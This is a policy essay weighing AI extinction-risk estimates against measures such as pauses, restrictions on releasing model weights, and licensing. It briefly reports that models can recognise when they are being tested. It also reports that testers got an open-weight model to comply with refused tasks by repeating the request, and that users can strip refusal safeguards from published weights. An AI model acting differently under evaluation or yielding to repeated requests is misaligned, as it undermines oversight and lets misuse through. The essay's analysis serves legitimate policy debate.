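Economists have done similar calculations with real data. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. To get from there to a budget, he multiplies cautious values for three factors. He assumes that a 1 per cent increase in safety spending reduces the risk by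 0.01 per cent of its size, that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product is about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year, counting only people alive now.

Jones's fuller model also has a break-even probability. At his main settings, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade if the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. His approximate formula gives a budget of zero if the risk is below about a third of one per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2050 was above that threshold, and the superforecasters' was well below it.

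Jones varied all his assumptions at random within wide ranges, and the best safety budget averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". But he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. So his results are little help in judging a pause, whose main drawback is delaying any benefits AI would bring.

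Two other calculations of how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to get that good give very different results. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), imagine a planner who weighs everyone's welfare. If extinction could happen only at the moment AI took over, the planner would accept the risk only if it were below 0.28 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), gets 97 per cent. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it at once then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of survival is more than 40 in 1,400, or about 3 per cent.

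The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 350, about twice the ratio between the final medians in the adversarial collaboration. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they value success differently. Bostrom's threshold is very sensitive to that value, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. He also counts only the interests of people who already exist. The threshold would be far lower if he gave weight to future generations.

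### Which policies an estimate already assumes

The model needs the probability of catastrophe without the measure, but a p(doom) usually already assumes some policy response. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the example of asteroids. If we were certain to divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop diverting them.

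Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent because she expects governments to adopt safeguards that make it nine tenths lower than it would otherwise be. Without those safeguards, her estimate is 10 per cent.

She puts p at 1 per cent with the safeguards in place, which is too low to justify the hypothetical pause, and at 10 per cent without them, which is high enough. This helps explain how Dan Hendrycks could come to support an indefinite pause after milder rules had failed.

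A policymaker can compare the risk with and without a reporting rule, leaving everything else as expected. This doesn't require imagining a world in which nobody takes any precautions. Such a world isn't a natural baseline for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they ask. But the reader who raised the asteroid example went too far in concluding that the lack of a natural baseline makes probabilities useless for AI.

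### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Experts disagree as much about what share of the risk a measure would remove as about the risk itself, and they rarely put a number on that share. An exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, an outcome far short of extinction. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, acquired certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

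| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the safeguards in full. Developers of the most capable models would keep their weights private and guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order would have to screen customers and orders. Together these safeguards would lower the estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, an r of 68 per cent, and remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Both ratios compare medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one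 expert believed. The 0.4 per cent figure also doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from keeping the weights private.

Once r is estimated, the model can give a budget. Cutting the annual chance of such an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, which would justify spending up to $8.5 billion a year at $10 million a life. This budget assumes that each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum for this category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the exact rule, which is to multiply the probability of an event by the average loss when it happens. If the average epidemic in this category were as deadly as Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people, the justified budget would be about 70 times larger.

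All of this depends on whether AI gives novices such abilities, and the evidence conflicts. Most participants expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to the experts' figures, this implied a risk of 1.5 per cent.

A later laboratory trial, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, pointed the other way. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the group with language models to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

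After learning the trial's result, 65 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The trial therefore weakens the case for safeguards on AI models, but only for models of the generation it tested. It weakens the case for screening DNA orders much less, because screening would also hinder an attacker who never used AI.

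### Who pays, and what cannot be undone

C combines costs that fall on different people into a single number. A restriction on open-weight models would burden the businesses and researchers who use them but would protect everyone. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that the old and the gravely ill have the most to lose from a delay in superintelligence.

His figure gives a rough break-even point for a one-year delay. About 62 million people, or 0.75 per cent of those alive, would die in that year. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would save more of the people now alive than it let die if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, though this would not compensate the patients who died waiting. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, the delay needs to remove only 7.5 per cent of that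 risk, but for someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough.

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar John McGinnis opposes regulating AI for existential risk, arguing that AI's benefits are certain while experts don't agree that the risk exists. His argument treats benefits and risks as a single choice. In the break-even model, the benefits count against a measure only to the extent that the measure reduces them. A pause might reduce them a great deal and a reporting rule hardly at all, so his argument is much stronger against a pause.

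Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, asks regulators who face a possible catastrophe to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal instead of weighing costs against benefits. They can then choose between two measures that would achieve the same reduction in risk by comparing only their costs, without settling the dispute over p. But p is still relevant to deciding how much reduction to aim for.

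The model also assumes that a choice is final, but sometimes it is possible to wait and learn more. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI is dangerous, in which case p is 10 per cent, and that otherwise p is zero. Her overall p is 1 per cent, so the full pause, which breaks even at about 1.7 per cent, isn't worth it. Now suppose that a year of research would reveal whether AI is dangerous, but that development would have to stop during that year for a later pause to be in time. Stopping for the year would cost 5 units and give her a one in ten chance of learning that the full pause is worth a net 250 units. That chance is worth 25 units, so waiting is worth 20 after its cost.

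The argument works only if the year produces an answer and going ahead can't be reversed. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a new technology later if its harms are irreversible. Some of the harms of delay are irreversible too, including the deaths Bostrom counts.

### When the loss is enormous

Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could make L almost as large as they liked. If L in the invented example were 10 million units instead of 10,000, the pause would break even at about 0.0017 per cent, and the sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would have to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. They say it would always make preventing extinction everyone's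 top priority, however weak the evidence.

The objection is strongest against people who combine a very small p with a very large L. It has less force against the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was 20 per cent. Even at low estimates, there is a case for action that doesn't depend on future generations. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive means about 8 million expected deaths. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even if the risk were as low as Yann LeCun estimates, their planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it.

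A very large L doesn't automatically favour restrictions either. With a loss of 10 million units and p at 10 per cent, a pause that cut the risk by 30 per cent would be worth about 300,000 units, and one that raised it by 10 per cent would do about 100,000 units of harm. The pause's cost of 50 hardly matters in either case. People who think extinction is incomparably bad therefore need to be most careful about whether a measure reduces the risk at all.

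### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

The argument so far has assumed that p is worth multiplying. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for extinction in their 2024 essay. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. This matters most for policies that impose large and uneven burdens, such as restrictions on open-weight models.

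They think a forecaster has only three ways of justifying a number to a sceptic, and that all of them fail for AI extinction.

Induction uses a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of other drivers in the same city, and changing the data might shift the result by 20 per cent. Nothing comparable to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas Groff's results vary widely, which supports their view.

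Deduction estimates a risk from a reliable theory. It works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and nuclear test data help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and no such theory exists for either.

The remaining way to estimate risk is for the forecaster to give a subjective judgement without fully explaining it. Narayanan and Kapoor read the 2022 tournament participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no special evidence or models behind it.

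A good forecasting record might still be a reason to trust an unexplained estimate. One reply is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but showing this would take a very long record. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better score, each would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, which scores squared error.

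So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters rarely differ. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent, and on those events F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, it is about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square, so it takes a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

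These totals depend on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1 per cent, much of the luck would cancel out. F's average advantage on the logarithmic rule would be about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and roughly a thousand questions would be enough. An institution could, over time, collect that many about ordinary rare events. It would still have to show that skill at forecasting them carries over to extinction by AI, so the argument depends mainly on the missing reference class.

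Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

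They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the break-even model, this means setting p close to zero, so a measure's other benefits must outweigh its cost. This is a stricter test than asking whether worried and sceptical experts both accept a measure. Both the 10 per cent expert and the 0.1 per cent expert would accept the invented reporting rule, but if p is zero it costs 0.1 units and prevents nothing. It would pass only if it had a benefit unrelated to catastrophe, such as helping customers avoid unreliable products.

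### Replies to the unreliability argument

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give numbers are still making a judgement. "Negligible" is also an estimate, and a vaguer one, since people understand such words very differently. Governments plan for nuclear escalation even though only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

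The Ukraine example shows that a crowd can respond sensibly to evidence about a war. It is weaker support for estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters could compare the invasion with many earlier ones and found out within weeks whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of outcomes that will be known soon and clearly, such as results on useful benchmarks or effects on jobs.

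The defenders have a stronger case when they apply the critics' objection to the critics' own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This amounts to claiming that r is negative. The claim concerns the same unprecedented event as the estimates they reject, and it has no better reference class. If nobody can say how likely extinction is, it's hard to see how anyone could be confident about which policies make it more likely.

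One reader who commented below the essay accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked why they shouldn't also have to help if it is high. In the worked example, going without the pause loses 250 units if the true p is 10 per cent, while adopting it wastes 47 if p is 0.1 per cent. A policymaker who can't tell which expert is right, and gives the worried one a 16 per cent chance, has an average p of about 1.7 per cent, enough to make the pause worth its cost. Uncertainty about p is therefore not in itself a reason to reject the pause. Doubt about r can weaken the case for it. If the policymaker thinks the pause is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to cut it by 30 per cent, the average r is 10 per cent and the break-even probability rises to 5 per cent. The worried expert would then need about a 50 per cent chance of being right for the pause to be worth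 adopting.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that an average of two unjustified numbers is unjustified, and that a state shouldn't restrict people based on it. Someone could hold this principle about government while privately thinking a catastrophe quite likely. But officials who follow it might have to wait for evidence that the public can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

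## Restricting the release of model weights

Waiting for better evidence is riskiest when a decision can't be reversed. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, because people who have downloaded them keep their copies even if the developer later takes the files down.

### What a restriction would involve

Governments could ban the release of weights for models above a set level of capability, or require tests for particular dangers before release. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to vetted researchers and later to everyone if no serious problem appears. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the research needed between stages takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

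Other proposals would stop American companies or government agencies from using open-weight models made in China. Such a rule wouldn't prevent anyone from publishing weights, although the two ideas became mixed together in the arguments of July 2026.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually can't see how people use an open-weight model, because users can run it on their own hardware. This lets a hospital use one without sending patients' records to a technology company, but it also lets an attacker use one without the developer noticing.

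Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers of closed models can monitor use, filter requests and ban customers only because they control access. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in published weights, but users can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

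Closed models have weaknesses too. People find jailbreaks, and some developers let customers retrain a model, which can weaken its safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can fix the problem for every user or shut the model down.

### Four premises

Supporters of a restriction need all of these claims to be true:

1. Some open-weight models would give attackers real help. This is a claim about risk.
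2. That help exceeds what attackers can already get from existing tools. This is also a claim about risk.
3. A restriction would keep the capability from spreading. This is a claim about the remedy.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than the loss to research, competition and defence. This is a claim about the remedy too, although the size of the gain depends on the size of the risk.

Evidence that AI is dangerous is relevant to claims about risk, but it gives no reason to think that a rule in one country would keep a model off the internet.

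### How much open models add for an attacker

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues compared open-weight models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

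Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps under different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model answers questions about viruses correctly while another shows that a search engine would have given the same answers, and both could be right.

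The best evidence on biology since then is the Active Site laboratory trial, in which novices with language models did no better on the three core tasks than novices with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that only nine of the 153 participants completed all three.

The comparison is weak because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

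Other measures favoured the group with language models. In that group, 69 per cent grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they added because the success rates were so low, and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences in one of the harder tasks.

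Kapoor and colleagues' steps help show how much the trial establishes. The threat it considered was a beginner working without expert help, and it measured how far such a person gets with ordinary web searches. It didn't test defences such as DNA companies' checks on orders, because the researchers supplied the materials. It used closed models with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The trial is therefore relevant to open weights, since someone who removes the safeguards from an open model has similar freedom.

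The models of mid-2025 therefore probably added only modestly to the risk from novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The trial also provides no evidence about people trained in biology, who can recognise a wrong answer.

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger for cyberattacks. AISI tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from the previous November. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers develop exploits, programs that take advantage of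 security flaws, and that its safeguards did not block the work.

These tests measure a model's ability more than its marginal risk. They don't show how many more attacks would succeed if people could download the model. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and criminals already have free attack software. In 2024, NTIA thought language models might only continue a long trend of attack tools becoming easier to get.

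The idea of marginal risk also has a problem, because the baseline changes as new models are released. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risks of closed models, other technology, and open-weight models already in circulation. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the release before. Each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the chance by 63 per cent. NTIA saw part of this problem and said that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

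Two years later, the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues asked for are still uncommon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations don't systematically measure models against existing tools, and it recommends explicit triggers for further evaluation. A comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, because users may retrain it in ways that weaken its protections, and the strongest models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

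### How far behind open models are

A restriction can work only while attackers have no comparable model from elsewhere. Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI trends, uses an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* gives a later result for cyber skills alone.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
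|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber skills, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

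The gap appears to be closing in AISI's figures but not in Epoch AI's. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled in July, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits. None of these figures measures the lag in biology.

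AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. Using the lag this way does not require restricting the release of model weights.

### Whether one country's rule would work

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Chinese companies made both, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have prevented their release. In most fields an attacker needs only one good model, so a national rule delays attackers only when that country's developers would otherwise have been the first to publish a dangerous capability.

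Some invented figures show how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 per cent a year if anyone can download a certain capability, and 0.2 per cent if nobody can. If an American ban delays the capability by three months, until a foreign company publishes it, the ban prevents 0.2 percentage points of risk. A worldwide rule that held for five years would prevent about 4 points, 20 times as much. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times greater would expect the American ban to prevent 2 points, which is still only half of what the worldwide rule would prevent under the original figures.

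Dario Amodei similarly argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not reduce the risk of attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In July 2026, after reports that officials were considering such a ban, Anthropic published his statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He accepts that attackers might use open-weight models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that these models may be riskier than closed ones. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI for its own army and police, which it could do without publishing anything.

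He would control the supply of advanced chips to China instead. He also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He says distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, American companies can pass on some of their models' abilities by selling access to them, even if they keep the weights private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

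Amodei wants compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also supports laws that would let a regulator block a model. Together these would restrict the publication of weights, but he objects to banning open models as a category before anyone has tested them. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that burden open ones. Amodei says protecting Anthropic from competition has never been his aim.

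### What a restriction would cost

Yann LeCun objects that central control of AI is the bigger danger, and this objection would apply even to a worldwide ban that worked perfectly. Kapoor and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say and do, while users of an open model can change its behaviour. If many services rely on the same few closed models, one fault can also affect them all.

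Restricting weights would also leave scientists unable to repeat some experiments, because companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues are cautious about how much open weights help, because some research also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) earlier considered other ways to pursue the aims of open release. One is to give vetted researchers access, but this does little for a small business that wants a cheap model of its own.

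AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from these lower prices as much as other users do.

Twenty-five companies and organisations argued for open weights in Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support this view, since companies that run their own models need chips.

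*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks and other critics suspected the two companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. OpenAI could sign the letter without deciding that the risk was small, because the letter concedes the risk and disputes only the remedy.

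The attack on Hugging Face that month gave the signatories their best example. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Hugging Face needed the same willingness to help that worried the British and American testers. Developers of closed models could meet some of this need by loosening restrictions for defenders they had vetted before an emergency.

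Cybersecurity is a favourable example for openness, since defenders can often repair a flaw soon after finding it. Amodei doubts that biology works the same way. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case. Neither he nor the signatories of the letter measured the balance between attack and defence, and he says rigorous testing before release should settle it. If he is right about biology, there is a case for restricting models with dangerous biological skills while letting companies publish models that are merely good at finding software flaws.

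### Accepting limits without expecting catastrophe

Someone can support such narrow limits without a high p(doom). The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, treats competition and the spread of AI as the right aims for policy. To get more American open-weight models, its October 2026 paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks models can be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, though the range of such models may be narrow.

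This restricts release, even though its purpose is to increase the number of releases. The institute's reasons are dependence on China, prices and security, and it offers no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Nvidia's co-signatories also allow for limits, because they accept protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they would ask for more evidence than Amodei would before imposing one.

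The biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 was unlikely, but they still expected that a package of safeguards, including keeping model weights private, would remove most of the risk that AI might add.

### How the US report of 2024 separated risk from remedy

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US government to study open-weight models, and NTIA published the resulting report in July 2024. The agency first asked whether the evidence showed a marginal risk. It found that no existing model gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet, and it thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear.

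NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. It also recommended that officials track the lag between closed and open models, set thresholds for action, and be prepared to restrict access if the risk grew.

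NTIA recognised that under this plan, proof of danger might arrive only after someone had published the dangerous model. Developers would keep publishing models while the government studied them, whereas development stopped during the research in the earlier example of an official who waits a year to learn whether AI is dangerous. Officials would get some warning because they can see a capability in closed models before it reaches open ones. NTIA expected this lag to last "months or years", and the estimates from 2026 put it at four to seven months. A government would have to notice the capability, agree that it was dangerous and act within that time, and it would still have no authority over a foreign developer.

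### Policy at the end of 2026

American policy has since moved towards promoting open-weight models. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026) reports that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan embraced them as a strategic asset. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, but the White House left out American open-weight models when it explained the details to companies on 4 August.

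Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports the terms of the White House's AI review plan, as people familiar with it described them to American media. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models that scored as "state-of-the-art" on cyberattack benchmarks. Open-weight models would be excluded, but might face review later if their abilities jumped. According to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check what the threshold for review is.

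The exemption probably makes little difference while open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, because the government will already have seen similar skills in a closed model. The November framework on open-weight risk also reserves the strictest testing for releases that surpass the closed frontier. But a test based on the frontier becomes less strict as the frontier advances. A model several months behind could be capable enough to help attackers and still escape review, and nobody could withdraw it after release.

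Officials are more willing to act against open-weight models from China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that the administration was considering making companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. The administration had not restricted the models themselves. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* quotes a White House official on 24 November describing "strong support" for open-weight AI as long-standing policy. Two Republican House committee chairs want to bar government agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power. Because the ban would depend on where a model comes from, it would not cover an American open-weight model with dangerous biological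 skills.

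## Licensing and approval before release

Rules about open weights cover only how a developer shares a model. Licensing would cover closed models too, and it could apply before a company has trained anything.

### What people mean by licensing

People use the word "licensing" for four different arrangements. A government can require companies to hold a license, which it can revoke, to train models above a certain size. It can approve models one at a time, usually after tests. It can require companies to register, publish their safety rules and admit outside auditors, but let them train and release models without permission. Or it can offer to test models but not require it.

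Only licensing a developer and approving a model are licences in the strict sense, because both make the company wait for an official's permission. The difference between these and rules that require only registration and audits matters most when the evidence is unclear. If tests can't show whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to wait under an approval rule, but under registration and audits it can release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

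Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also have to keep an outside verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, but not the developers.

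The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. The bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" far below mass death, at a single incident with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

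### The case for requiring permission

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could take licences away. That July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued that frontier AI needs special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread quickly once a model exists. They proposed safety standards, registration and a way to enforce the standards, with licences as one option. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing by an independent body.

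The best argument for licensing is that other ways of controlling companies come too late. Fines and lawsuits deter a company when it can pay for the harm and the victims can sue, but a company couldn't pay for an epidemic that killed millions, and those victims couldn't sue. A licence also makes the company, which knows more about its model than anyone else, produce the evidence about its safety. Since competitors would face the same rule, a company wouldn't lose customers to them by waiting for better tests.

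An official could accept this argument without having her own p(doom). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has estimated a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover much more than extinction. A regulator could reasonably ask a company whose chief executive gives such an estimate to show that its next model is safe.

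Recent proposals have mostly stopped short of licences. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal returned that year with a bill that, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require the Energy Department to test models before they reach the market. CongressDocket, an unofficial guide to legislation, puts the minimum fine for violations at $1 million a day. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks rather than permission to release.

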